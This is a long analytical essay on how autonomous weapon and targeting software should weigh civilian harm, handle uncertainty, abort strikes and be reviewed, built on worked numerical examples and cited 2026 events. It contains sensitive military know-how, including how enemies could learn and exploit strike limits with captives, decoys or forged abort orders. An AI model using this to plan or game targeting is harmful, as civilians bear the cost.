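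Averaging has the opposite weakness when the unlikely outcome is a good one, because a small chance of a large benefit can justify certain deaths. After al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in August 1998, President Clinton authorised cruise missile strikes on a supposed meeting of its leaders in Afghanistan and on a factory in Sudan. Osama bin Laden was not at the meeting. Chapa suggests that killing him then might have prevented the attacks of 2001 and the American war in Afghanistan, and that the good would surely have outweighed the harm. That may be true, but a program that gave a strike a 1% chance of preventing 100,000 deaths would count this as 1,000 lives saved. It would then approve the strike even if 900 bystanders were certain to die, though nobody could check whether the 1% should have been 0.01%.

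The law limits expected-value reasoning by requiring the military advantage to be "concrete and direct". Gillard points out that harm to civilians has no matching requirement, so it can count even when it arrives indirectly, for example through lost power or water. She also considers the hope that aid agencies will relieve the harm afterwards too speculative to be given meaningful weight. An expected-value rule that treated distant gains and distant harms alike would not follow this reading of the law.

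### Outcomes that vanish from the sum

A program cannot list every possible outcome, so it has to leave some out. Zurek and colleagues keep only outcomes whose probability exceeds a threshold t, which stands for a "reasonable chance", but they give t no value. If t were 5%, a 4% chance of killing 100 people would count as zero expected deaths instead of four. Over 100 such strikes, the program would predict no deaths, although an average of 400 people would die and the chance of at least one strike killing 100 people would be about 98%.

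The result also depends on how finely an analyst divides up the outcomes. A 12% chance that one of three neighbouring buildings collapses would count, but none of it would count if the analyst recorded a separate 4% chance for each building.

The usual defence of ignoring unlikely outcomes is that it saves computing time, as Zurek and colleagues mention. But a designer could save nearly as much time by dropping only outcomes whose probability multiplied by harm is tiny, and adding a small allowance for everything dropped. This rule would keep a 4% chance of 100 deaths but could drop a 4% chance of a broken window. It would also fit the law better. Gillard treats a harm's foreseeability and its likelihood as separate matters, and says "expected" does not imply any particular degree of certainty. On that reading, a low probability reduces the weight of a foreseeable harm without removing it.

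### Why approved strikes turn out worse than their estimates

Selection causes an error even when every estimate is unbiased. Suppose a force considers 200 strikes, each of which would kill 10 civilians on average. The estimates follow a bell curve centered on 10 with a standard deviation of 4, so about two-thirds fall between 6 and 14. The force approves any strike with an estimate of 5 or less.

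An estimate of 5 is 1.25 standard deviations too low, and about 11% of estimates are at least that low. So 21 of the 200 strikes pass, and each is expected to kill ten people, twice the limit. Their estimates average about three, for a predicted total of some 65 deaths, but about 210 people die. The estimates were unbiased as a whole, but the limit let through only those that were too low.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes a version of this problem that arises when someone compares several options and picks the one that looks best. That option usually looks best partly because of an error in its favor, so on average it disappoints. The case with a limit is closer to the one in *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013), where people overvalue a prospect because they chose it for passing a threshold.

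The curse gets worse as the number of options grows. *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* quotes an AI textbook's figures for options that are all equally good. The average disappointment is about 0.85 standard deviations with three options and about two with 30. In the example above, where every plan kills ten people, the lowest estimate will be about 6.6 deaths among three plans and about 2 among 30. Software that tries thousands of release positions may well find a better one than a person would, but its estimate will also be further from the truth.

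The effect shrinks when the options really differ, because the option that looks best is then more often the best. It shrinks more slowly than Smith and Winkler first thought. Smith and Winkler (2007), *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, corrects a simulation error that had made the disappointment too small. When three options are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, not the 0.22 first published. With plans that would kill 6, 10 and 14 people, the planner picks the best one 73% of the time, and the estimate for the chosen plan is still about two deaths too low.

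The remedy is to move each estimate towards the average harm from similar past strikes, with less reliable estimates moved further. Suppose past strikes of this type killed 10 people on average, with a standard deviation of 4, and the estimates have a standard error of 4. The corrected figure is then halfway between the estimate and 10. An estimate of 4 becomes 7, and only an estimate of zero meets the limit of 5 after correction.

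If all the estimates are equally reliable and come from the same type of strike, the correction doesn't change their order, but it does change which of them pass a limit. When reliability varies, it can also change the order. An estimate of 6 from live video, with a standard error of 1, becomes about 6.2. An estimate of 4 from an old population table, with a standard error of 4, becomes 7, so the first strike is the better choice even though its original estimate was higher.

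The same problem occurs in other fields. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) find that the experiments companies select for launch often have exaggerated effects, and they propose a similar correction. The statistics blog post *The optimizer’s curse* (2026) mentions an article, published a year after Smith and Winkler's paper, that overlapped substantially with it and used the same kind of analysis.

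The method's weak point is its starting average. One commenter under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that the corrected estimates still rest on prior ones, so the method might only mask old mistakes. This objection is serious for targeting because the starting average would have to come from investigated strikes, and the American estimating method had never been calibrated on real results when Lewis and his colleagues studied it in 2018. Until such data exist, a force can at least have a second team estimate each approved strike without seeing the first figure. In the example, the second estimates would put about 19 of the 21 approved strikes over the limit. The check works only if the second team's errors are independent of the first team's, so the second team should not use the same population table.

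### What waiting is worth

Many rules only test whether a strike is acceptable now. Suppose destroying a target is worth 10, and the harm to the civilians around it counts as 8. Striking now has a net value of 2 and doing nothing has a value of 0, so a program that compares only these two options will fire.

If the crew waits ten minutes, there is a 60% chance that the civilians leave and a 20% chance that the target escapes. Assume that these are independent. When the target stays, the strike yields 10 if the civilians have gone and 2 if they haven't, so waiting is worth

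0.8 × (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2) = 5.44

That is more than twice the value of striking now. Waiting stays better until the chance of escape reaches about 71%, because 0.29 × 6.8 is roughly 2. But if the target were a mortar that would probably cause harm worth more than 3.4 during the ten-minute wait, the crew should fire at once.

Waiting can improve the expected result even when nobody moves, because the crew may learn who is there. Suppose a building is equally likely to be empty or to hold enough people for the harm to count as 16. The average harm is again 8, so striking now has an expected result of 2, with a 50% chance of hitting a full building. If the crew instead spends ten minutes finding out whether the building is empty, with the same 20% chance of losing the target, and fires only if it is, the expected result is 0.8 × 0.5 × 10, or 4.

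Both calculations use expected value, so this is not an objection to expected value itself. A program goes wrong when it leaves waiting off its list of options, or when it rejects a strike and stops watching. If the harm had counted as 12, striking now would be worth −2 and the program would drop the target, even though waiting for the civilians to leave would be worth 4.8.

The crew cannot wait indefinitely. If the civilians are still there after ten minutes, the crew can redo the calculation, but it should not reuse the 60%, because people who have stayed that long are more likely to be at home than passing through.

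### When nobody knows the odds

The 1% estimate for the depot fire may be little more than a guess. If the true chance is 1%, a tester still has a 37% chance of seeing no fire in 100 realistic trials and about a 5% chance of seeing none in 300, so even 300 trials without a fire would not rule out 1%. If the true chance is 0.1% instead, expected deaths fall from 3 to 0.3.

The standard approach is to average the experts' guesses. If one expert believes 0.1% and another 1%, and both seem equally credible, the program uses 0.55% and gets 1.65 expected deaths. The strike is then allowed under a limit of 2, even though one expert's guess implies 3 deaths. A figure of 1.65 based on 500 investigated strikes would also look the same, so a reader can't tell whether the number comes from data or from averaging two guesses.

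In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues adapt a framework from the United Nations' climate panel to set thresholds for tolerable risk. They would separately assess the likelihood of an event, its severity, and the strength of the background knowledge behind both. Background knowledge is strong when there are relevant data, the assumptions are valid and experts agree. They think a very unpredictable weapon might still be acceptable if it could do hardly any damage.

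This improves on a single number, but someone still has to decide how much caution to require when knowledge is weak. Blanchard and colleagues leave the tolerance levels to a forum of governments and other interested parties, and admit that it is hard to say whose appetite for risk should count. The people on the shopping street bear most of the risk but are unlikely to take part in that forum.

An order can also set a default for cases where the risk to civilians is unknown. Gillard cites a 2010 directive for the international force in Afghanistan that required commanders to determine that no civilians were present before approving a strike, and prohibited the attack if they could not assess the risk. A program that enters zero when it has no figure for the number of people in a building has the opposite default, because the missing figure counts in favor of firing.

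Chapa argues that armed forces also have a moral obligation to make better predictions possible, by improving the algorithms and by training commanders to recognise when software is likely to fail. He describes a commander who expects plan A to kill ten people and plan B to kill 100, and reasonably chooses A, when in fact A kills 100 and B would have killed ten. The commander is not to blame, but 90 more people are dead than necessary. Chapa doesn't think uncertainty makes proportionality unusable, since commanders have always had to apply it without knowing exactly where their bombs would fall.

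### An enemy who learns the rule

The number of civilians beside a launcher may change with the rule a force adopts, unlike the probability of fire or mechanical failure. An enemy who knows that the limit is five can put six captives next to the launcher.

Suppose a force faces ten launchers, and a strike on each is expected to kill one bystander. The enemy then places six captives beside each of four launchers. If the force keeps to its limit on expected bystander deaths, it destroys the other six launchers and kills about six people. If it disregards the captives, it destroys all ten and kills about 34. In legal terms, Gillard counts harm to involuntary human shields as incidental harm because the attack physically kills them, even though the enemy put them there.

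Disregarding the captives might lead the enemy to stop taking them, because it would no longer help, or it might give an enemy who gains from pictures of dead civilians a new reason to continue. In either case, the first 24 captives would die before anyone knew how the enemy would respond. A consistent expected-value reasoner would compare whole policies rather than single strikes, and include the enemy's likely response to each policy. That comparison depends on a forecast of the enemy's behaviour, which is probably the least reliable number in the calculation.

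An enemy can also use decoys to reduce the military gain from each strike. Suppose a district has 20 real launchers, and ten strikes, at two expected deaths each, kill 20 people and destroy ten launchers. The enemy then sets up 40 convincing decoys among the ten remaining launchers. If the strikes continue as before, the next ten also kill about 20 people but destroy only about two launchers, so about ten people die for each launcher destroyed, instead of two. An enemy who wanted civilians to die could put the decoys on shopping streets to increase the deaths from each strike.

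Keeping the rule secret helps less when a program applies it than when people do. Officers' decisions vary, but if a program always fires when four bystanders are present and never when there are six, anyone who records its strikes and the targets it left alone can work out its limit. Varying the limit at random would make it harder to learn, but a family's safety would then depend on a random number, and it is hard to imagine a commander defending that in public. Frequently updating the program's estimates seems better. After two or three strikes on decoys, the program should lower its estimate of the probability that the next launcher is real, or stop and refer the decision to a person.

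### Summed gains and particular people

Most of the objections so far have been about wrong numbers. Some critics also reject adding up harms and benefits across different people. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined a technician getting painful electric shocks in a television station's transmitter room. Nobody can free him without interrupting a football match that a huge audience is watching. Scanlon thinks we must free him however many people are watching, because no single viewer loses anything comparable.

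A similar case arises in targeting if a program adds up small benefits to many people. Suppose attacks from a drone base rarely kill anyone but keep 100,000 people in shelters every night. A strike on the base has a 50% chance of killing a family of four who live next door, which is two expected deaths. If the program counts a night in a shelter as one ten-thousandth of a death, preventing one night of attacks counts as much as preventing ten deaths, so the strike goes ahead. Someone who agrees with Scanlon would say that the family's objection to a 50% chance of dying is much stronger than the complaint of any one person in the shelters.

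This objection can favour the option that risks a disaster. In the workshop strike, three particular people face certain death, while in the depot strike, 300 people each face a 1% risk. If strikes are judged by the largest risk to any one person, the depot strike is much better, even though it could kill all 300. A designer who wants to respect individuals and also avoid massacres must therefore decide which takes priority when the two conflict.

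A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, can reply that holding fire also puts particular people at risk. If the rocket launcher fires, those it kills will have names and families too, though the program can't yet identify them. The consequentialist can add that people who did not know where in the war they would end up would choose the rule that gave them the best chance of surviving, which is the rule with the fewest expected deaths.

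The first point is strong when lives are at stake on both sides, but weak when one side faces only nights in a shelter. The second would be more convincing if everyone were equally likely to be near the base or in the city. The people next door to the base bear the risk of every strike on it, while a city on the other side of the front benefits. Nobody asked them to accept this arrangement, and they would have good reason to refuse.

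Winter would let states agree on a compromise that gives extra weight to the deaths an attack causes. If each death counts three times, a strike that kills six people has to save more than 18, but a large enough gain still outweighs any number of deaths. Dorsey (2025) goes further in *Proportionality under Pressure*, the policy note behind the Hague Centre's warning about "numerical computations". She denies that absolute arithmetic values can settle proportionality in advance, and thinks commanders are supposed to find the assessment difficult because of what is at stake.

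### Five alternatives and four strikes

The table compares the alternatives on the same four strikes, using invented limits. The workshop and depot strikes are described above. The tower strike has a 4% chance of bringing down a block of flats and killing 100 people. Each of these three strikes would save five lives. The launcher strike would certainly kill six bystanders, but it would stop a rocket that is about to kill 40 people.

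| Rule | Workshop: 3 certain deaths | Depot: 1% chance of 300 | Tower: 4% chance of 100 | Launcher: 6 certain deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value: save more than you kill | Allowed (5 against 3) | Allowed (5 against 3) | Allowed (5 against 4) | Allowed (40 against 6) |
| Prohibition: no strike that may kill a civilian | Barred | Barred | Barred | Barred |
| Cap: at most a 0.5% chance of 50 or more deaths | Allowed | Barred (1%) | Barred (4%) | Allowed |
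| Average of the worst 5% of outcomes: at most 20 deaths | Allowed (3) | Barred (60) | Barred (80) | Allowed (6) |
| Worst case: at most 20 deaths | Allowed (3) | Barred (300) | Barred (100) | Allowed (6) |
| Referral | An officer decides | An officer decides | An officer decides | An officer decides, if there is time |

For the depot, the worst 5% of outcomes are the 1% in which 300 people die and another 4% in which nobody does, so their average death toll is 0.01 × 300 ÷ 0.05, or 60. Bank regulators use the same kind of measure, called expected shortfall, for trading losses.

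The three rules in the middle agree on these four strikes but would disagree on some others. A strike with a 90% chance of killing 49 people passes the cap, because it has no chance of killing 50, but the other two rules bar it. A strike with a 0.1% chance of killing 300 people passes the cap and the worst-5% rule, where it scores 6, but fails the worst-case rule.

### What each alternative costs

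An **absolute prohibition** applies however valuable the target is, so nobody can get around it by exaggerating that value, and nobody has to decide how much military gain justifies a civilian death. In the launcher case, following it spares six people but leaves 40 to die. Taken literally, it would also stop a force from attacking almost anything, since every missile has some chance of going astray, and an enemy could protect a launcher with one captive. Prohibitions work better when they cover what the attacker aims at, such as a hospital, than when they cover every possible side effect. The Afghan directive fell between the two because it required commanders to determine that no civilians were present, which is demanding but possible.

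The **cap on mass casualties** can lead to more deaths on average. Suppose each depot strike would save 5 lives but has a 1% chance of starting a fire that kills 300 people. A force that passes up 100 such strikes avoids 300 expected deaths but gives up 500 lives it would have saved, a net loss of 200. If the real chance of a fire is 2%, the strikes would kill 600 people on average, and the cap would save a net 100 lives. The break-even point is 5 ÷ 300, or about 1.7%. So a cap makes sense as insurance if estimates of small probabilities are often too low, even for someone who thinks that a death in a crowd matters no more than any other. They probably will be too low among strikes approved because their estimates fell under a limit, since that selection favors underestimates.

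Analysts may also be tempted to lower estimates near a cap, since a strike that fails at 50 likely deaths can pass at 49. The **average of the worst outcomes** largely removes that temptation, because one death more or less barely changes it. But it requires more data. Only ten of 200 investigated strikes fall in the worst 5%, so failing to count the people in one basement could change the average considerably. Somebody also has to choose the percentage, which affects the score. With a 1% tail instead of 5%, the depot would score 300.

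**Worst-case rules** still depend on judgments of probability, because someone has to decide which outcomes are likely enough to consider, and that cutoff is the threshold t again. The rule also has to count the worst case of doing nothing. If the rocket might hit a chemical plant and kill 10,000 people, comparing worst cases requires the strike even if it is certain to kill hundreds of bystanders. If analysts list disasters only for the strike, the same rule forbids nearly every strike. The method is reasonable when the list of outcomes is short and agreed, which is rare in a city.

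**Referral to a person** works best for cases that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. An officer may realise that the six people beside the launcher are captives, or that the launcher is a plywood decoy like three others found that week. But review takes time. If each case takes ten minutes, one officer can decide 48 in an eight-hour shift, so a program that refers 100 a day will leave more than half of them waiting. If the rocket will launch in three minutes, referring the case has the same effect as holding fire, because the launch will happen before the officer decides.

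Dorsey describes other ways referral can fail. People trust a machine's recommendation too much. They also anchor on the first figure they see, so a commander who starts from "three deaths expected" may adjust only slightly when new information suggests 30. And those who mostly follow recommendations may gradually lose the skill to judge for themselves. A force could reduce the anchoring by asking the officer for a rough judgement before showing the estimate. It should also show the spread of possible outcomes, because an officer who sees only "three", like the program, can't tell the workshop from the depot.

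A designer can combine these rules, applying prohibitions first, then a limit on the worst outcomes, and then a comparison of expected values that includes the option of waiting. An officer can decide the cases where the figures are guesses or the answer is close. Each layer bars some strikes that would have saved more people than they killed, so there should be few layers, and somebody should count the strikes they prevent as well as those they allow. For the pickup, the comparison would favour waiting for the open road. If the pickup turned towards the garage first, the program would refer the strike to an officer, who would need to see the chance that a shop on the street stores gas cylinders as well as the average of two.

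## Writing abort rules that can still work

An officer who approves the strike on the pickup may have to cancel it while the missile is in the air. Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I requires an attacker to call off or pause an attack once it "becomes apparent" that the target does not count as a military objective, or that it has special protection, as a hospital does. The same duty applies if the attack would probably cause excessive civilian harm.

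The article doesn't specify to whom this must become apparent. An operator watching video may notice a child, but nobody can if the missile lacks a camera or a link. As with wounded fighters, leaving out the camera is not a good excuse. But the law doesn't require every weapon to be recallable, since armies may fire artillery shells that nobody can call back. A sensible middle position is to set stricter launch conditions for weapons that are harder to stop.

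### The American termination clause

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete an attack within the time, area and other limits that commanders and operators intend. A weapon that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input" before continuing.

This clause protects civilians only as well as the limits do. If a commander sets the area as a whole district and the time as a whole afternoon, a drone that hits a pickup full of farmers there that afternoon has stayed within both limits. The "other limits" could include one on civilian harm, but only if someone writes it. The directive also doesn't apply to mines, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator steers by hand.

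For operator-supervised weapons, which select targets themselves while a person watches, the directive adds that operators must be able to end an attack before it does unacceptable damage, even if the weapon has malfunctioned.

The directive may have changed in 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update it. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dates the memorandum to 5 June, so the deadline was 3 September. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Just Security published *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026). In the autumn, Outlook India described the directive as current policy without mentioning a new version. That is weak evidence that the 2023 wording still applies, so a legal reviewer should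 confirm it does before relying on it.

### What triggers a stop, and who may order it

An abort trigger has to be something that the weapon or its crew can detect in time. A missile might be able to follow the rule "divert if more than two bystanders are within 20 metres of the pickup", but it cannot follow "abort if the attack becomes disproportionate". Other triggers for the pickup could be a match score below 0.75, a lost track, a sign of surrender, or the expiry of the officer's approval.

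The target may also change after the attack is approved, so that the approval no longer fits it. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to hide, and it is unclear whether the drones may hunt them one by one. Any enemy tank is normally a lawful target, but nobody has checked what is near each one now. A cautious rule would suspend the attack when the formation breaks up, though the enemy could then escape by scattering.

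The operator's power to stop an attack also depends on what happens if the operator does nothing. According to a 2023 interview with the chief executive of the weapons company Anduril, the operator of its Altius drone must make the final call to engage or abort, so there is no attack without the operator's decision. With an operator-supervised weapon, the attack goes ahead unless somebody stops it. American doctrine may be moving towards operator-supervised weapons. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, relaying Bloomberg, reports that a doctrine revision approved in April foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

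More people can have the power to stop an attack than to start one. A force could let anyone in the crew, or the program itself, stop the strike on the pickup, while only the officer who approved it could restart it. This would lead to more mistaken stops. If five people each stop 2% of good strikes by mistake, and their mistakes are independent, about 10% of good strikes will be stopped.

### Sixteen seconds

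Stopping an attack takes time. Suppose a camera and its software need 4 seconds to detect someone entering the danger area, an operator needs 6 seconds to decide, the order takes 1 second to reach the missile, and the missile needs 5 seconds to get clear. That adds up to 16 seconds, so the crew cannot save anyone who enters during the last 16 seconds before impact.

If people enter at random, once every five minutes on average, the chance of at least one entry in the blind period is

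1 − e^(−16/300) ≈ 0.052

or about 5%. The next table compares the operator with an onboard program that decides in 1 second and needs no radio link, which shortens the blind period to 10 seconds.

| Average time between entries | Operator decides (16 seconds) | Onboard program decides (10 seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| 5 minutes | 5% | 3% |
| 1 minute | 23% | 15% |
| 10 seconds | 80% | 63% |

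On a busy street, neither version protects people much. An abort rule therefore can't replace the pre-launch estimate of civilian harm, and that estimate should include people who will probably arrive too late for the missile to turn away. Real arrivals are less random than the formula assumes. A school may release 200 children at 15:00 and nobody for the next hour.

The figures for the strike on the pickup are worse. The missile flies for 20 seconds and can divert only during the first 12. It takes 11 seconds to detect people, decide to divert and transmit the order, so the operator can save only people who come into view in the first second. If children come round the corner nine seconds after launch, the order reaches the missile at second 20, as it hits. An onboard program would have 3 seconds to detect the children and start the turn.

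This missile could truthfully be described as having an abort function, but an operator could hardly ever use it. A designer could reduce the delay by letting the program divert the missile without an operator's approval, or by choosing a slower weapon that can turn away later in its flight. The designer should also plan for a slow operator rather than an average one. If the decision takes 12 seconds instead of 6, the blind period in the first example grows to 22 seconds and the chance of an entry rises to 7%.

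### When the link or a sensor fails

If the radio link fails, no operator can order a stop, and the weapon has to follow a default, which for some weapons is to continue the attack. Just Security reports that earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American drone that dives into its target, could keep pursuing a selected target after losing the link.

The military reason for that default is that if losing the link always stopped an attack, an enemy with a jammer could stop every attack. Suppose jamming cuts the link in 30 of 100 attacks, and an operator with a working link would have stopped 5% of those 30. If the weapons carry on, an average of 1.5 attacks that should have been stopped go ahead. If they turn away, the force loses an average of 28.5 good attacks. Carrying on is therefore the better default only if the harm from a bad attack is less than 19 times the benefit of a good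 one.

That ratio will differ from place to place, so the default should too. A missile aimed at a warship far from other traffic could carry on, while one above a shopping street should divert. A drone that can circle has the better option of suspending the attack and trying to restore the link.

An abort rule should specify what happens when a sensor fails. If a program continues unless it detects a bystander, it will also continue when its camera fails, because a dead camera detects nobody. A safer rule allows it to continue only if a recent image shows the area is clear. But cameras drop frames, which can trigger needless aborts under this rule. If the missile has a 1% chance of losing its picture each second, it has an 11% chance of losing it at least once in the 12 seconds when it can divert. Requiring two bad seconds in a row before aborting reduces the chance of a needless abort to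 about 0.1%, but the missile then flies for one more second without a picture when the camera has really failed.

### Where the weapon goes instead

A diverted missile still comes down somewhere, and people may have walked into the vacant lot since the drone crew last looked. If there is a 5% chance that two people are there and the missile would kill both, each diversion causes 0.1 expected deaths. That risk is justified if the diversion saves three children, but not if it was triggered by a dropped camera frame when the road was empty.

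Other ways to abort are also dangerous. A missile that destroys itself in the air scatters fragments, and one that disarms itself can still crush someone and leave explosives where a child could find them. A drone that flies home brings a live warhead back to its crew. The rule should rank these options before launch, and somebody should keep checking the lot as long as the missile can still reach it.

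A late order to divert can do more harm than no order. If the missile starts its turn at second 15, it may land on a house between the street and the lot. The software should block orders to divert after second 12, and the operator's screen should show how much time is left before that cutoff.

### Flicker, false alarms and fakes

A score near the threshold can make a weapon switch back and forth between attacking and aborting. Suppose the missile computes a new match score every second and must abort below 0.75. The pickup's scores average 0.78, with a standard deviation of 0.04. If the scores are independent, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 12 scores falls below 0.75, although nothing about the pickup has changed. A missile that turned away at each low score and came back at each high one could run out of speed between the street and the lot.

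Making every abort final stops the missile from turning back and forth, but then it aborts 95% of the time. A better rule requires a higher score to launch than to continue. If the missile may launch only at targets whose scores average 0.85, the chance of a needless abort falls to about 7%. The threshold for continuing must still meet the legal standard on its own, because the attacker's duty to resolve doubt continues after launch.

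False alarms are harder to fix because they affect how the crew treats the rule. Suppose that in 50 of 1,000 strikes somebody enters the area early enough for an abort to help. The detector catches 45 of them but also raises a false alarm in 95 (10%) of the other 950 strikes. About two-thirds of the aborts are then mistakes. If false alarms keep diverting missiles to vacant lots, the crew will be tempted to switch the detector off, which would also prevent the 45 useful aborts. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, more than four in five aborts would be justified.

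Designers are also tempted to weaken safety rules that cause false alarms. American crash investigators found that Uber's engineers, worried about false alarms, had programmed the test car that killed Elaine Herzberg to delay emergency braking for one second after it detected a hazard. A force could require a named officer to approve switching off an abort rule, and have the rule switch back on automatically after a few hours. The crew should also see the image that caused each abort, so that they can check whether the system detected a child or mistook a dustbin for one.

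An enemy may be able to turn a missile away by placing a heated, child-sized dummy beside a rocket launcher or by forging an order to stop. Ignoring such triggers would be a poor response. If nine out of ten child-sized shapes beside launchers are dummies, a force that ignores them will hit a child in about one of every ten such strikes. A circling drone can suspend the attack for a minute and look from another angle, which makes each fake less useful to the enemy. A missile in its last seconds has no time for a second look, so it has to treat a possible dummy as a child. The drone could also pause when it receives an unverified order to stop and ask for confirmation.

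### When holding fire kills

"When in doubt, do not fire" suits a drone hunting a pickup truck, because the drone has no crew and can often try again. In a missile-defence system, the same rule can be deadly. Suppose a radar picks up an object with a 70% chance of being a missile that will kill ten people at a base and a 30% chance of being a friendly aircraft with two people on board. If the interceptor always works, firing leads to 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 expected deaths, while holding fire leads to 0.7 × 10 = 7.

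That doesn't justify the opposite rule, "when in doubt, fire". If the aircraft might be an airliner with 290 people on board, firing would cause 87 expected deaths. The break-even point in this example is about 23 people on board. The default for a defensive system therefore has to depend on what else could be in that airspace, and it should change if an air corridor opens halfway through a shift.

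The table compares possible abort rules for the drone and for a gun that defends the base against mortar rounds and missiles.

| Part of the rule | Drone attacking the pickup | Gun defending the base |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A weaker match, a lost track or new bystanders | The object turns away or proves to be an aircraft |
| Who may stop it | Anyone in the crew, or the program | The crew's commander, or the program on clear evidence |
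| Link to headquarters fails | The missile diverts, or the drone circles before launch | The gun keeps defending, within a set range and time |
| Main sensor fails | The missile diverts | The gun stops, and people take cover while the crew tries a second sensor |
| Where the weapon goes | A lot that the crew is watching | Shells burst in the air before they fall |
| Too late to stop | 12 seconds after launch | When the shells leave the barrel |

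The Department of Defense partly recognises this difference. Its directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons. It exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they fire only at objects, not people. The directive also says that reducing the risk of failure does not mean "never engaging targets".

A similar exemption covers weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. The argument for firing when in doubt is much weaker there, since holding fire would usually risk only a machine. The termination clause applies to both attack and defence. If a defensive gun can't stay within its limits, it must stop or get input from an operator, and there may be no time for that during a massed attack. The people who set those limits therefore need to decide beforehand how much doubt is acceptable when the gun fires.

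### The abort rules in the codified key

The "codified key" that Musandu proposed in 2014 has several rules for stopping. He wanted the switching software on both the drone and its missile, which makes sense because only the missile can turn away after launch. The "mistaken-abort" rule that spares the toddler depends on this.

The "impossible-abort" rule, despite its name, blocks an attack from starting if the weapon detects errors in the key, such as a sensor fault. It doesn't cover a fault that appears after launch. Under the "cessation of hostilities" rule, the weapon works with a command centre to stop when a ceasefire timetable takes effect. A weapon that had lost contact could still follow a timetable stored before launch, but it would not receive word of a truce the two sides agreed an hour later. An approval that expires would limit how long it could keep fighting.

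Two other rules apply when a new key arrives while an earlier one is in force. Under the "by-pass" rule, the weapon notes the new key but continues to follow the old one. Under the "override" rule, it cancels the earlier action "if not initiated or finalized" and waits for another key. Musandu gives no test for choosing between them. If the first key marks a man as hostile and the next, a second later, marks him as undetermined, the weapon continues the attack under by-pass but stops it under override. By-pass would help against flicker, but it could also make the weapon ignore a surrender. Override would let the weapon respond to a surrender, but flicker could also stop an attack. It is also unclear whether an attack counts as "initiated", and so can no longer be cancelled, once the missile has left the drone.

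The rules for broken weapons seem to conflict. One rule makes a weapon disarm itself when it can no longer move, and another makes it destroy itself. If the rules are read literally, a breakdown triggers both, causing a "key clash" that cancels both. The next key would presumably cause the same clash, leaving the weapon armed and stuck in the road. Ranking the rules would fix this. A further rule makes the weapon destroy itself if hostile forces capture it, and Musandu includes no check for bystanders.

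### Zaporizhzhia and Bakhmut

The Russian drone that killed three civilians at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 apparently had no link that anyone could have used to stop it. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons*, relaying the New York Times, reports that the drone had no components for remote piloting. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) likewise says forensic analysis showed that it flew without a link to an operator. Wreckage is imperfect evidence, however, because an explosion can destroy parts.

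The New York Times investigation suggested that the software picked the propane tanks, but Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that operators programmed the drone to destroy them. Both could be true if people chose the type of target and the software picked out the tanks. In that case, people had decided to attack a gas station before the drone took off, and the attack was already unlawful at that point unless the station served some military purpose.

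The drone failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians. Its software may have had an abort rule, though none of these accounts describes one. To protect the civilians, the software would have had to detect them and find somewhere safer to crash, and a drone that couldn't get over a building may not have been able to get there.

The Ukrainian test took place about two years earlier. Castellanos-Jankiewicz reports that a swarm of ten drones hit a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two soldiers, probably the first people killed by autonomous drones. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI had identified the targets. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead", he said of the selected area. Taken literally, this describes a rule to attack everything in an area, with no exception for a medic or a soldier who surrendered, but he may have been exaggerating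 what the drones could do. It is unclear whether their crew could have recalled them.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that once jamming cuts the link, people can be held liable only for choices made before launch, and that courts are unlikely to convict a commander for deaths nobody could foresee. He wants a binding treaty to close that gap. Others hold that whoever launches the weapon remains responsible under existing law, including for taking precautions. On recall, the second view seems stronger, because a commander knows before launch whether anyone will be able to stop the weapon.

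If nobody can recall a drone and it has no abort rule of its own, its whole flight is a blind period. Suppose the flight takes ten minutes from the crew's last look at the area, and somebody enters the area every five minutes on average. The chance that somebody walks in before impact is then 86%. To reduce that chance to 5%, the commander would have to choose a place that people enter only about once every three and a quarter hours.

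## Testing and reviewing the rule set

A commander who launches a drone that nobody can recall has to trust its rules and the numbers in them. Reviewers can find some mistakes in the rules at a desk before anyone builds the weapon, but others show up only in trials or in the records of real attacks.

### Six checks, in order

The reviewer first traces each rule to its source. A ban on attacking hospitals comes from the law, and no commander can change it. A limit of five civilian deaths for a mortar crew comes from a brigade order that will expire. A minimum match score of 0.75 may be a number an engineer chose just to make the program run. The reviewer then takes each legal duty and looks for the rule that carries it out. This can reveal missing rules, such as one for wounded fighters or one for delaying an attack until a targeted pickup leaves a shopping street.

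The next check covers units and signs. In the earlier apartment building example, 600 square metres at 20 people per 1,000 square metres gave 12 people. That density equals about 1.9 people per 1,000 square feet. If one file gives the area in square metres and another gives the density per 1,000 square feet, the program multiplies 0.6 by 1.9 and calculates about one person in the building, well within a limit of five.

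The reviewer changes one input at a time to check that each one moves the decision in the right direction. Adding a bystander should never turn a refusal into an approval, and raising the target's value should never turn an approval into a refusal. The reviewer can run this check without knowing the right answer for any particular strike, and it would have caught the inequality that appears reversed in the 2023 model by Zurek and colleagues.

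The reviewer then tries cases just on either side of every threshold, where small programming mistakes tend to matter.

| Rule | Allow | Refuse | Mistake that this can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
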